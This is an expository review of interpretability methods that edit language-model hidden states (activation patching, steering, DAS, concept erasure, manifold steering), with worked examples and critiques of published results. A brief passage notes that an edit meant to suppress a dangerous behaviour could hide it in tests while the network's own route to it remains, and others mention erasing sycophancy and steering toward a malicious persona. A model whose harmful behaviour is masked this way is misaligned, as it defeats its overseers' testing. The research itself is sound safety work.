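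Requiring plausibility also helps exclude adversarial examples. On images of handwritten digits, *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations* (2021) found that the closest counterfactuals mostly looked adversarial, while the plausible ones often showed a new digit that was easy to recognise. This is an impression from a few images, and nobody can check hidden states by eye in the same way.

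"Plausible" has also meant different things. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) distinguishes closeness to the original, changes to the "right" features, faithfulness to the data distribution, and origin in the training data. It notes a lack of direct evidence that closeness or the choice of features makes a counterfactual more plausible to people. The question is simpler for a hidden state because it depends on how the upper layers respond, not on how plausible people find the numbers.

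### How edits leave the natural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) ask how often edits produce unnatural states and when this is harmful, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They begin with activation patching, in which a researcher runs a network on two inputs and copies part of the hidden state from one run into the other. The resulting state may be one that no real input would produce, even though every copied number comes from a real input.

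Suppose a layer has two numbers and its natural states fill a disc of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge. A patch that takes the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2 · r from the centre. In general, a patch that combines u₁ from one state with v₂ from another falls outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > r². If the states were spread evenly over the disc, this would happen for about 9% of random pairs. If the natural states all lay on the edge, almost every patch would give a point that is not on the edge.

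The result generalises beyond discs. If no patch ever takes a state out of the natural region, the region must contain every combination of values that the individual numbers can take. Each value in a combination occurs in some natural state, so we can start from one of these states and copy in the other values one at a time, and the final state will still be natural. Among convex regions (those that contain the straight line between any two of their points), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes contain every such combination.

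The axes can also be concept directions instead of single neurons. Editing *grass* while holding *field* fixed is then safe for every image only if any amount of grass can occur with any amount of field. Abid and colleagues limit each concept's range, which assumes that any combination of values within those limits can occur.

The proof shows that some patches must leave the region, but not how far real edits go. Grant and colleagues therefore measured three methods on language models:

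- Mean-difference patching is another name for steering with a difference of means. They used it on 100 texts to change which attribute the model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, associated with which entity.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features and then rebuilds it. They compared 2,000 rebuilt states from the same model with natural ones.
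- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new axes for the hidden layer. Copying the values along some of these axes from one run into another should then change the output as a hypothesis about the network predicts. They took 1,000 edited states from an earlier experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters.

The earth mover's distance is the average distance that the points of one set must travel to turn it into another. For all three methods, this distance was greater between altered and natural states than between two sets of natural states. The autoencoder rebuilt the states without editing a concept, so the whole difference in its case came from the rebuilding.

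Grant and colleagues stress that this does not make the methods invalid. The distance covers every direction in the layer, including those where a change does not affect the output.

### Unnatural states that do no harm

If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 leaves the result unchanged. Slides by Grant and colleagues give an example where W has rows (1, −1) and (2, −2), and v = (1, 1). Adding v or 100v to any state has no effect on the product, however unnatural the new state is. Similarly, if g is the function that all the upper layers compute together, adding v does not affect the output if g(z + v) = g(z) for every state z that matters.

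Even this depends on what the researcher wants to know. Adding v changes the individual products inside the multiplication, and these changes cancel only when the products are summed. A claim about the sum therefore still holds after the edit, but a claim about one weight's contribution may not.

An edit can also be harmless if the later layers use the edited value only coarsely. Suppose that they respond only to the sign of one concept's reading, and that this reading is about +3 in images where a second concept is strong and about +1 where it is weak. Copying +1 into an image where the second concept is strong produces a pair of readings that never occurs naturally, but the sign stays positive, so the output doesn't change. Grant and colleagues suggest that this kind of divergence is acceptable if only the decision boundaries matter.

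The "if" is important for the doctor. She sees a probability, not just a class, and it can change well before any decision does.

### A decision that changes through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show how an edit can succeed for the wrong reason. The hidden state has four numbers and feeds three ReLU units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75z₁ + 0.25z₂ + 0.5z₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(z₂ − 0.5)

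unit 3 = ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a score above zero means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average of class A minus the average of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this vector to the B states to turn them into A states.

| State | z | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
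| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both patches change the class to A. In case 1, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is zero for every natural state of either class. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the patch had reproduced what makes a state an A, but the network never uses unit 3 to classify a natural state as A.

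Case 2 is less clear. The patch activates unit 1 at 0.25, as the first natural A state does. But z₄ is still 0.5, left over from class B, while every natural A state has z₄ = 0. If z₄ were 0 in the patched state too, unit 1 would be at zero and the class would not change. So the patch uses a normal unit, but it reaches that unit's threshold only because z₄ has a value that indicates class B in natural states.

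Grant and colleagues then project the patched states onto the convex hull of class A, which here is the line between its two natural states. The change of class disappears, and they take this to confirm that the original effect came from an unnatural activation. The test supports this conclusion less than it appears to, because in both cases the nearest point on the line is the average of class A, which the network gives a score of zero. The projection would therefore undo any patch that ended nearest to this point, regardless of which units the patch used.

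The average is the only point on the line that doesn't score above zero, but it shows that a state can lie within the convex hull of a class without the network classifying it as a member. Maragno and colleagues use the same kind of hull for loan applications. The problem could also affect methods that use averages of natural states as targets, such as the extra training loss that Grant and colleagues propose.

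Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a related illusion that doesn't need a nonlinearity. Suppose a network turns an input x into h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and computes its output as 2h₂ + h₃. Unit 1 has no effect on the output, and unit 2 never varies. If a researcher takes the value along the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally from a run with x = 5 and copies it into a run with x = 1, both units rise by 2. The output rises from 1 to 5, the same output as copying unit 3 would give.

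They suggest two checks. The researcher can remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output and copy only the rest. In this example, the rest is unit 2, which is zero in both runs, so copying it changes nothing, which exposes the illusion. She can also compare how much natural states vary along each part of the direction.

### Changes that appear only in another context

An edit can look harmless and still alter how the network behaves later. Grant and colleagues extend their example with an output layer for three classes and a number v₄ that represents the context, such as information that arrives from elsewhere in the network. The outputs are

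A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 · unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + v₄ − 1

The network predicts the class with the largest output, and ties go to the earlier letter. In the first patched state, unit 3 is 0.5, so A and B are both 0.25 and C is v₄ − 0.5. The network therefore predicts A, as the researcher intended, unless v₄ exceeds 0.75, in which case it predicts C.

Grant and colleagues say that v₄ would not naturally lead to class C below a value of 1, but their own formulas give a limit of 1.25. Unit 3 is zero in all four natural states, so the score for C is v₄ − 1, which exceeds class B's 0.25 only if v₄ is above 1.25. Between 0.75 and 1.25, therefore, the patched state gives C and no natural state does. The patch from case 2 doesn't have this problem, because it leaves unit 3 at zero and the output layer gives the same result as for the first natural A state.

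Grant and colleagues call such effects dormant behavioural changes. A test in which v₄ stayed below 0.75 would never reveal this one, however many inputs it included. Ruling out all such changes would require testing every context, which they consider infeasible. They recommend reporting how far edited states diverge from natural ones and testing each edit in varied contexts.

### Larger effects than the network produces itself

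All these networks are artificial. Real ones can at least partly resemble another example of Grant and colleagues, in which two numbers cancel each other. A network decides by the sign of

z₁ − z₂ + 0.5z₃ + 0.5z₄

and in every natural state z₁ equals z₂, so only the last two numbers matter. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) scores −1. Copying only z₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which also scores −1. A researcher could easily conclude that z₂ carries the decision. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in practical models.

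However, partial cancellation seems common. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare copying a learned direction with copying the whole hidden state at the same place. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the network behaves roughly linearly between the two states. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the example above, copying everything lowers the score by 2, but copying everything except z₁ lowers it by 4.

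One experiment replaced a positive film review with a negative one, or the reverse, and measured how far this changed a small language model's preference between "terrible" and "great". Copying the whole of the last hidden state before the output has exactly the same effect as replacing the review. Copying a single direction learned by DAS had three times that effect in that model, and 2.0 to 4.8 times across six small models.

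At most places earlier in the network, the learned directions had a larger effect than the whole state. They changed the output even where copying the whole state had no significant effect. These changes were mostly small and worked largely through attention, which determines how much a language model draws on each earlier word. It is unknown whether any ordinary input could activate these pathways.

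Most of the excess comes from the usual training objective for DAS, which rewards ever larger effects on the output. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

This suggests that methods for editing concepts may differ in whether they favour directions with an outsized effect on the output. Laguna and colleagues search for a change in a probe's reading, so their search does not select for such directions. Abid and colleagues search for whatever changes the label, and Khorasani and colleagues for whatever changes the next word, so their searches might. This remains a conjecture, because Tanyel and Ayvaz studied only copying between runs.

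### Explaining a network or correcting it

In their slides, Grant and colleagues note that after a successful edit, a researcher might claim to have found either "a computational pathway that does X" or "the computational pathway that does X". The patch in case 1 supports the first, weaker claim, because activating unit 3 makes the network choose class A. It doesn't support the second, because natural A states never activate unit 3.

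A claim about how a network normally works needs evidence that the edit acts through the network's normal mechanism. But the edited state need not always occur naturally. For example, separating the effect of a necktie from that of a moustache may require a state that never occurs naturally. Some established experiments add noise to hidden states for similar reasons.

An independent check on an explanation can also make up for missing plausibility. Abid and colleagues had planted the faults themselves, so they could judge their explanations without knowing whether the edited states were realistic. This check isn't possible for an unknown fault in a network, because there is no known answer to compare the explanation with.

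A more reasonable requirement is that an edit should not work through parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. With ReLU units, a researcher can compare the units an edit switches on with those active in natural states of the intended class. In the small example, the first patch fails this check and the second passes, even though the second depends on the remainder in z₄.

Grant and colleagues also outline a stricter procedure. It fits a flat surface to the natural states of the intended class that lie closest to the edited state, and takes the vector v from this surface to the edited state. It then adds v to many natural states, and the divergence counts as harmless if the output never changes by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, both patches in the example would fail. For the second patch, v is (0, 0, 0, 0.5), and adding it to the first natural A state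 raises the score from 0.25 to 0.5.

The two checks disagree about a network with only three units. Grant and colleagues describe the procedure as an approximation that can fail, especially with dormant changes, and list the lack of a "principled, reliable method for classifying harmful divergence" as a remaining gap. They consider any divergence that the later layers don't cancel potentially harmful, but think a large enough set of test cases will do for many practical projects.

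The doctor's correction is one of these practical cases. If edited predictions are more accurate than unedited ones for patients whose diagnosis is known, she has a good reason to use them, whether or not the edited states are natural. Unnatural edits did improve predictions on Laguna and colleagues' synthetic data. But she can't infer from such an improvement that the network normally uses fractures to make its diagnosis.

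Fine-tuning strengthens the case for accepting unnatural states. Laguna and colleagues fine-tune the upper layers on edited states, so those layers have been trained on them even though the states still never occur naturally. This helps only with edits like those used in training, which always set concepts to their true values. If the doctor adds a fracture that the patient doesn't have, she may produce a state unlike any the upper layers have received, natural or edited. The test cases also have to cover the contexts in which she will use the edits, such as other scanners and side views, because a dormant change could appear in any context they omit.

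The risk is greater when an edit is meant to remove a dangerous behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that an edit trained to suppress a behaviour is also trained towards an effect, so it may work through a route that the network doesn't normally use for that behaviour. The behaviour would then disappear in tests while the network's own route to it remained. They have not tested this. Their experiments covered only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, whereas developers make such edits to the instruction-tuned models that people use.

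## Do edits that follow natural activations work better?

The upper layers can respond misleadingly to activations unlike those they were trained on, so some researchers now design edits to keep activations close to natural ones. Work on counterfactual inputs suggests three ways to do this.

A counterfactual search can run over the codes of a generative model. To turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, it adjusts the code from which the model draws the digit, so every candidate is something the model can draw. FACE instead follows paths through dense data. It connects a refused applicant at £30,000 to an approved one at £45,000 through real applicants at £34,000, £38,000 and £42,000, and avoids gaps where there are no applicants. Other methods pull the search towards a class prototype. If approved applicants on average earn £50,000 and have one open loan, then of two approved applications equally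 close to the original, the search ranks one near that average above one with six loans.

Three ways of keeping counterfactual explanations plausible have rough counterparts in hidden layers. Manifold steering moves a position along a fitted curve and converts it back into a hidden state, much as a generative model converts a code into a data point. MANCE takes short steps among neighbouring natural activations, much as FACE does among data points. The counterfactual latent loss pulls edited states towards an average of natural ones, which serves the same purpose as the prototype in prototype-based methods.

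### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues ask the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They record the hidden state at layer 28 and keep the 64 directions in which the states vary most. They then average the states of all questions with the same answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards the average for Wednesday. The seven averages form a loop in calendar order, and the researchers use a smooth curve through them as the activation manifold.

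To steer from Monday to Thursday, they replace the model's hidden state with points further and further along this curve and let the later layers compute next-word probabilities. Ordinary steering instead moves the hidden state in a straight line, by adding a growing share of the difference between the two days' averages.

Suppose the seven days' averages are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 (the real loop is less regular). The point halfway from Monday to Thursday along the circle lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.45 from each. The point halfway along the straight line lies near the centre, 0.8 from Tuesday and Wednesday and 1.2 from Saturday, so it isn't close to any day.

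As edits moved along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday. Along straight lines, probability jumped between days that are not adjacent, and near the middle of these lines, unrelated words sometimes received more probability than any single day.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the probabilities that the model produces without edits, then measured how far the outputs along each path were from this curve. They defined the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero if the sets are identical and grows as they overlap less.

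They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a series of outputs along the second curve and searching for hidden states that would produce them. The table shows how well these states traced the activation manifold, compared with a straight line (an R² of 1 is a perfect match).

| Task | Distance from natural outputs, along the curve | Distance from natural outputs, straight line | R² of the states found in reverse | R² of a straight line |
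|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The method also works in two dimensions. The model read sequences of words that followed paths on a 5 × 5 grid it was not shown, and its hidden states came to form a curved sheet. Steering along one direction of the sheet changed the row but barely changed the column, and steering along the other did the opposite. In a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering in a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination.

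These results have limited relevance to concept edits. The curved and straight paths begin and end at the same two averages, so changing Monday to Thursday outright produces the same hidden state either way. The curve helps with intermediate values, such as an age between 36 and 91, and perhaps with corrections that stop partway, as Laguna and colleagues' do. For a yes-or-no concept such as "fracture present", the two paths are the same, because there are only two averages and the smoothest curve through two points is a straight line.

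The method also requires knowing how a concept's values are ordered. Wurgaft and colleagues knew the order for days and ages, and they leave more abstract concepts, such as refusal and flattery, to future work.

### Erasing a concept along the manifold

MANCE keeps only the part of a probe's gradient that lies along the directions in which neighbouring natural activations vary. Let û be the resulting direction, scaled to length 1. The update is

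z' = z − λ(z · û)û

With λ = 1, this would remove exactly the part of z that lies along û. But Avitan and colleagues choose the largest λ, up to 64, that keeps the step within a tenth of r, the average distance from z to its neighbours. On their text data the average was 29.31. For example, if z · û = 0.02 and r = 6, the step can be at most 0.6 long, so λ is 30 and the part along û goes from 0.02 to −0.58. The method repeats this for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight rounds, because a new probe can detect traces of the concept that the old one missed.

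Erasing a concept has a different aim from setting it to a new value. A doctor who sets "fracture" to 1 wants one state to give a particular reading. Erasure succeeds if nobody can work out the original values from a collection of edited states. An edit that swapped every "yes" and "no" would set all the values as intended but erase nothing, because a new probe could learn the reversed code. Erasure also has no obvious target on the manifold if every natural state has some value of the concept, as in Canby and colleagues' sentences, where every subject is singular or plural.

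Avitan and colleagues therefore measure leakage, which is a new probe's accuracy on the erased concept minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common value. For example, if 60% of the people in a data set are men and the probe predicts gender correctly for 75% of the people, leakage is 15 percentage points. The researchers also measure how much accuracy probes lose on other concepts, called control concepts, and compare methods under the same limit on this loss.

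Of their 119 settings, 39 use text and combine 13 language models with three concepts: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), gender and safety. The control concept for gender is profession. The other 80 settings use image embeddings of celebrity photographs. Each of 40 attributes is erased twice, once with the five attributes most correlated with it as controls and once with the five least correlated.

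Before the first round, the strongest version, MANCE++, applies LEACE to the states, removing the difference between the group means. It then removes the two directions in which the groups' spreads differ most. An unconstrained version prepares the states the same way but follows the probe's full gradient. The table shows their average leakage on text, in percentage points. Each average covers only the settings in which the method stayed within the limit.

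| Limit on accuracy lost on the control concept | MANCE++ | Unconstrained version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 (33 of 39 settings) | 5.7 (20 of 39) |
| 3 points | 0.0 (37 of 39) | 9.8 (30 of 39) |
| 5 points | 0.0 (38 of 39) | 10.0 (32 of 39) |
| 10 points | 0.0 (39 of 39) | 9.8 (33 of 39) |

Avitan and colleagues attribute this difference to the manifold constraint, but the unconstrained version also lacks the limit on step length and uses λ = 29.31 for every state. In the example above, this gives a step of 0.59, about the same as before. If z · û were 0.2 instead of 0.02, the step would be 5.9, almost the whole distance to the neighbours, whereas MANCE would still stop at 0.6. Some of the damage to other concepts could therefore come from the length of the steps rather than their direction.

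The results from using the preparation alone support this suspicion. At the 3-point limit, it left 8.9 points of leakage and stayed within the limit in 38 settings, so the unconstrained steps removed no further leakage on average and did extra damage. A better comparison would still limit step length but not project onto the neighbours' directions. Another would project onto the same number of random directions instead.

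MANCE compares well with other researchers' methods. Without any preparation, it leaked 2.0 points at the 3-point limit, against 9.4 for IGBP and 4.0 for Obliviator, which also remove nonlinear traces. But these methods differ from MANCE in many ways besides the constraint, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether Obliviator stayed within the limit in 13 settings or in all 39.

The zeros in the table probably understate the leakage somewhat. For each setting, the table reports the round with leakage closest to zero on the test data. The text settings have 2,400 test cases, so chance alone shifts a measured accuracy by about one point, and the best of 60 rounds tends to look better than it is. The probe that measures leakage is also smaller than the one that guides the edits (128 hidden units against 512). Neither problem explains the gap between the two versions, because both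 problems apply to both versions.

### Pulling edits towards an average

Grant and colleagues use the counterfactual latent loss to train the axes along which distributed alignment search (DAS) copies values from one run into another. Suppose that a researcher copies "striped" from a picture of a zebra on sand into a picture of a horse on grass. The edited state should then represent a striped animal on grass. The loss takes natural states that have both of these values, averages them into a target c, and penalizes the edited state z' for its distance from c:

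½|z' − c|² − ½cos(z', c)

The second term favors a z' that points in the same direction as c. The loss shapes the axes during training and is not used in later edits.

Grant and colleagues tested a modified version of the loss on artificial hidden states. Two numbers in each state determine its class. One is near −1 or 1, and the other is near 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes ten classes. Another 16 numbers are noise. They trained a small network to predict the class, then used DAS to find the axes for the two meaningful numbers.

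The earth mover's distance between edited and natural states along the meaningful axes was 0.032 with the usual objective, which rewards edits for producing the intended class, and 0.007 with the counterfactual latent loss alone. The edits produced the intended class in 99.7% of cases with the usual objective and 99.9% with the counterfactual latent loss.

The shorter distance is expected because the loss trains for it. Grant and colleagues may also have widened the gap by keeping the axes with the shortest distance for the new loss but those with the highest accuracy for the usual objective. The accuracy is more impressive because this version of the loss never uses the network's output. It therefore doesn't push DAS toward directions with an outsized effect, the problem that Tanyel and Ayvaz found with the usual objective.

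They also learned axes on four closely spaced classes and tested them on four widely spaced ones, and vice versa. The new loss gave higher accuracy on the unfamiliar classes. Across 30 training runs, accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the distance. These runs mix three kinds of training, so other differences between them may partly explain the trend.

Grant and colleagues tested the loss on a Llama-based language model with 7 billion parameters by adding it to the usual objective in an earlier DAS experiment. When the loss had a small weight, it brought the edited states closer to natural ones while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. They warn that reducing this distance lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't remove it.

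The target c can itself be unnatural. On a circle of radius 1, the average of two points a quarter-turn apart lies inside the circle, 0.71 from the centre. In the small ReLU network described earlier, the average of class A did not count as a member of the class. Manifold steering also uses averages, but it takes a separate one for each value of the concept and follows a curved path through them all.

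### Natural outputs as a measure of success

The main score for manifold steering favours the method almost by construction. Between Monday and Thursday, the curve passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight line passes through neither. If the later layers treat those averages like ordinary states, the outputs at those averages must be close to the usual outputs for Tuesday and Wednesday, which the second curve passes through.

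The score also counts an answer as natural only if it is typical of these questions. An answer split evenly between Monday and Thursday counts as unnatural, because no question about a single day produces it. But if a prompt could mean either day, an even split would be the right answer, and a straight path might come closer to it.

The car experiment is even more circular. Wurgaft and colleagues calculate the "output" probabilities of the car's positions from the distances between the hidden state and the average for each position. The correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two curves therefore compares the hidden states with a function of themselves. The blurred pictures are better evidence because the network's own decoder produced them and anyone can see that they are wrong.

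The reverse experiment is less circular, because the search targeted only outputs and still found states near the activation manifold. But the search was limited to 32 of the directions in which natural states vary most, so it could not have found states elsewhere in the layer that might produce the same outputs.

MANCE and the tests on unfamiliar classes avoid the problem because accuracy on profession or on a new class does not depend on how natural a state looks. The equivalent test for the doctor would be to repeat the X-ray edits with and without a manifold constraint, match the two versions on the probe's reading, and compare diagnostic accuracy.

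### How far to trust a fitted manifold

Each method depends on an estimate of the activation manifold. MANCE approximates the manifold with a flat patch around each state. The text settings provide 7,200 training examples for layers with 896 to 5,376 dimensions, and the image settings provide only 1,200 for layers with 768. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate gets worse where natural states are sparse or the manifold curves sharply.

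Curvature causes errors that add up, even when every step is tangent to the curve. Suppose the natural states lie on a circle of radius 1, and each step has length 0.1 and follows the tangent at the nearest point of the circle. Each step is at right angles to the radius, so it adds 0.01 to the squared distance from the centre. After 60 steps, the state is √1.6 ≈ 1.26 from the centre.

MANCE finds new neighbours after each step, but nothing in its update pulls a drifting state back. Its limit on step length also loosens as the state moves away from its natural neighbours, because r grows. Manifold steering avoids this drift by placing every edited state on the fitted curve, but the curve may be wrong between the averages.

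Repeating the fit on different data would reveal some of these errors. Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes such a check for concept directions estimated from pairs of texts that differ mainly in one concept. Researchers split the pairs at random into two halves, estimate the directions from each half and measure the angles between the two sets of directions. If the angles are large or vary a lot from split to split, or if a few directions explain little of the difference between the texts, the concept may have no clean set of directions in that layer. The same check would work for MANCE's local patches. The check can't detect an error that both halves share, such as a type of patient missing from the data.

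### Rare combinations

A constraint learned from common cases can prevent a correct edit in an uncommon one. Suppose that fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart usually occur together. A patient's neighbours then vary ten times as much in the direction where both readings rise as in the direction where one rises and the other falls. A doctor wants to raise only "fluid", the direction (1, 0). MANCE weights each direction by its spread, which would turn this edit into (5.5, 4.5), so the heart reading would rise by 0.82 for every unit of fluid. If the method kept only the direction in which both readings rise, they would rise equally. Weighting by the square of the spread would give a local version of the Mahalanobis edit.

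The constraint helps if the doctor has no opinion about the heart, because fluid makes an enlarged heart more likely. If she can see that the heart is normal, the constraint is a hindrance. She could add the heart's current reading to the target, but if she can edit only along the shared direction, she can't raise one reading without changing the other.

More data would help, since a combination may be missing from the sample only because it is rare. If it occurs in one image in 500, a set of 1,200 images contains about two examples, too few to show how such states vary. Grant and colleagues had a similar shortage with their language model. Few examples in the data set had the combinations of values that their edits were meant to produce, so they generated inputs that did.

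In MANCE's image experiments, MANCE++ kept the accuracy loss within one point for 39 of the 40 attributes when the controls were the least correlated attributes, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated. This shows how much correlated concepts matter, but not whether the constraint caused the difference, because erasing "male" without affecting "wearing lipstick" would be hard for any method.

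The counterfactual latent loss should cause less trouble with rare combinations, because once training has fixed the axes, an edit can combine any values along them. Grant and colleagues trained the axes on eight of the ten classes in the artificial data and tested them on a set that included the missing two. The edits still almost always produced the intended class. This was an easy case because the ten classes form a complete grid, in which every value of one number occurs with every value of the other, whereas fluid and heart size do not form such a grid.

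## What could actionability mean for a hidden state?

Actionability comes from research on algorithmic recourse. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that she can act on. Besides fixed features such as age, they describe features that can change in only one direction, such as having a PhD, which she can gain but not lose. Marital status can change, but they suggest that it should not count as actionable.

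These rules give each applicant her own set of permitted actions. For a linear classifier, Ustun and colleagues either find the easiest permitted action that changes the decision or prove that there is none. The proof is useful because a search can fail to find an action that exists. Suppose a lender approves only people who have all ten yes-or-no features on a list, and one of those features can never change. Anyone who lacks that feature has no recourse, even if no classifier could be more accurate. An applicant who does have recourse might receive several options: cut her credit cards from five to three, cut her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

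An action can also change features other than the one it targets. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a loan applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender requires her salary plus five times her balance to reach $225,000, and she is $25,000 short. In the nearest counterfactuals, she earns $100,000 or has $30,000 in the bank. But if she saves 30% of her salary, each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the total, so a raise of $10,000 is enough.

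Advice from a counterfactual can also fail because of side effects. A counterfactual might tell rice farmers to move their paddy uphill, but the air cools by about 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the features named in a counterfactual generally leads to that counterfactual only if those features don't affect any others. They therefore search for the set of actions that takes the least effort instead of the nearest counterfactual. This search requires a causal model of how the features affect each other.

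### Every edit is possible

Anyone with access to the activations can easily write any vector into the hidden layer, so no part of the hidden state is fixed in the way the applicant's age is. The numbers within a layer affect only later parts of the computation, not each other, so writing z' produces exactly z'. If the probe is linear, some edit always gives the desired score.

A requirement that every edit meets can't separate good edits from bad ones. But the loan applicant is also aiming for a state that a real application could have, and she knows her salary. A concept edit may lack either of these features, so we can ask whether any input would produce the edited hidden state, and whether the user knows enough to set the concept.

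### Could a prompt produce the edited state?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies whether any prompt can produce the states that steering creates in a language model. A prompt is a sequence of limited length, made of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts. Each prompt produces one state at a given layer and position. These states are isolated points in a continuous space, so a vector chosen at random would miss all of them with probability one.

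A steering vector is not random, however. Researchers usually compute it as a difference of means from the same network's states, so adding it to one prompt's state could in principle produce exactly another prompt's state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely never share a state, and Mishra and colleagues extend this proof to rule out such a match.

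In the original proof, the squared distance between two prompts' states is a function D(θ) of the network's weights θ. If the network is built from sufficiently smooth functions, D is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A single choice of weights with D(θ) > 0 rules out the first case. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution then give D(θ) > 0 with probability one, and a finite number of training steps can't map a region with volume into a set with none. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state.

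For steering, D(θ) becomes the squared distance between the steered state of one prompt and the natural state of another. The difference of means is a real-analytic function of the weights, so the same argument works if D(θ) is nonzero for some choice of weights. Mishra and colleagues construct such weights. For any two different prompts, the steered state of the first therefore almost surely differs from the natural state of the second. Because there are only countably many prompts, this almost surely holds for all pairs at once.

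The theorem requires at least two prompts in each of the two groups whose means are subtracted. At least one pair of prompts must differ in length, and no position may hold the same token in every prompt of a group. Chat models usually wrap every prompt in the same markers, so the last condition often fails as written, although Mishra and colleagues say that all practical sets of prompts meet these conditions. The proof seems to need weaker conditions, because its construction fails only if the two groups differ in some uniform way, such as when all prompts in one group end with one token and all prompts in the other end with a different one. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks or numerical rounding.

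It concerns edits that add a vector. If a researcher instead replaces a state with one recorded from another prompt, the new state is reachable, at least on its own, because the model has already produced it.

### How close can a prompt come?

Exact equality is a very strict standard. A random number between 0 and 1 almost surely has more than six decimal places, yet it is always within a millionth of a number with six. Similarly, a steered state could differ from every state that a prompt produces and still be extremely close to one of them. By the same counting argument, most points on the curves used for manifold steering are probably unreachable too, so requiring exact reachability would rule out careful edits as well as careless ones.

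Whether some prompt produces a state close to a given edited state depends on where the prompts' states lie, which we can't infer from the number of prompts. In a layer of 2,048 numbers, a grid with ten values for each number has 10²⁰⁴⁸ points. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are more possible 410-token prompts than grid points, but their states could still all be far from the edited one.

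Mishra and colleagues looked for matching prompts with SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. It tries every token in the first position until one produces the recorded state, fixes that token, and moves on to the second position. The tests used small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and two steering vectors with ten prompts each. SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural states, with distances of about zero. It found no match for steered states, even at the first token, and the nearest candidates were far away.

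The distances are less informative than they seem because they mostly reflect the length of the vector that the researchers chose to add. If steering adds λv at one layer, the steered state is λ|v| from the original one. When Mishra and colleagues picked the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back. For example, they steered a model towards a malicious persona while it read a question about getting ahead in one's career. The nearest tokens spelled out the same question, to which the unsteered model gave its usual advice. With a small enough λ, the original prompt would count as an approximate match.

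A more useful test of approximate reachability is whether any prompt produces a state closer to z' than the original prompt does. In these experiments, changing a token rarely achieved this. But SipIt searches only prompts of the original length. The first position also has only as many possible states as there are tokens, because nothing comes before it. A longer prompt might produce a closer state at later positions.

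Mishra and colleagues also tried longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the question. In Llama, adding examples moved the hidden states further from the steered ones, even when the answers became more like the steered answers. When told to copy a steered answer, the model reproduced it word for word, but its hidden states still didn't match. These results make a close match less likely for the vectors tested, but don't rule one out. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work.

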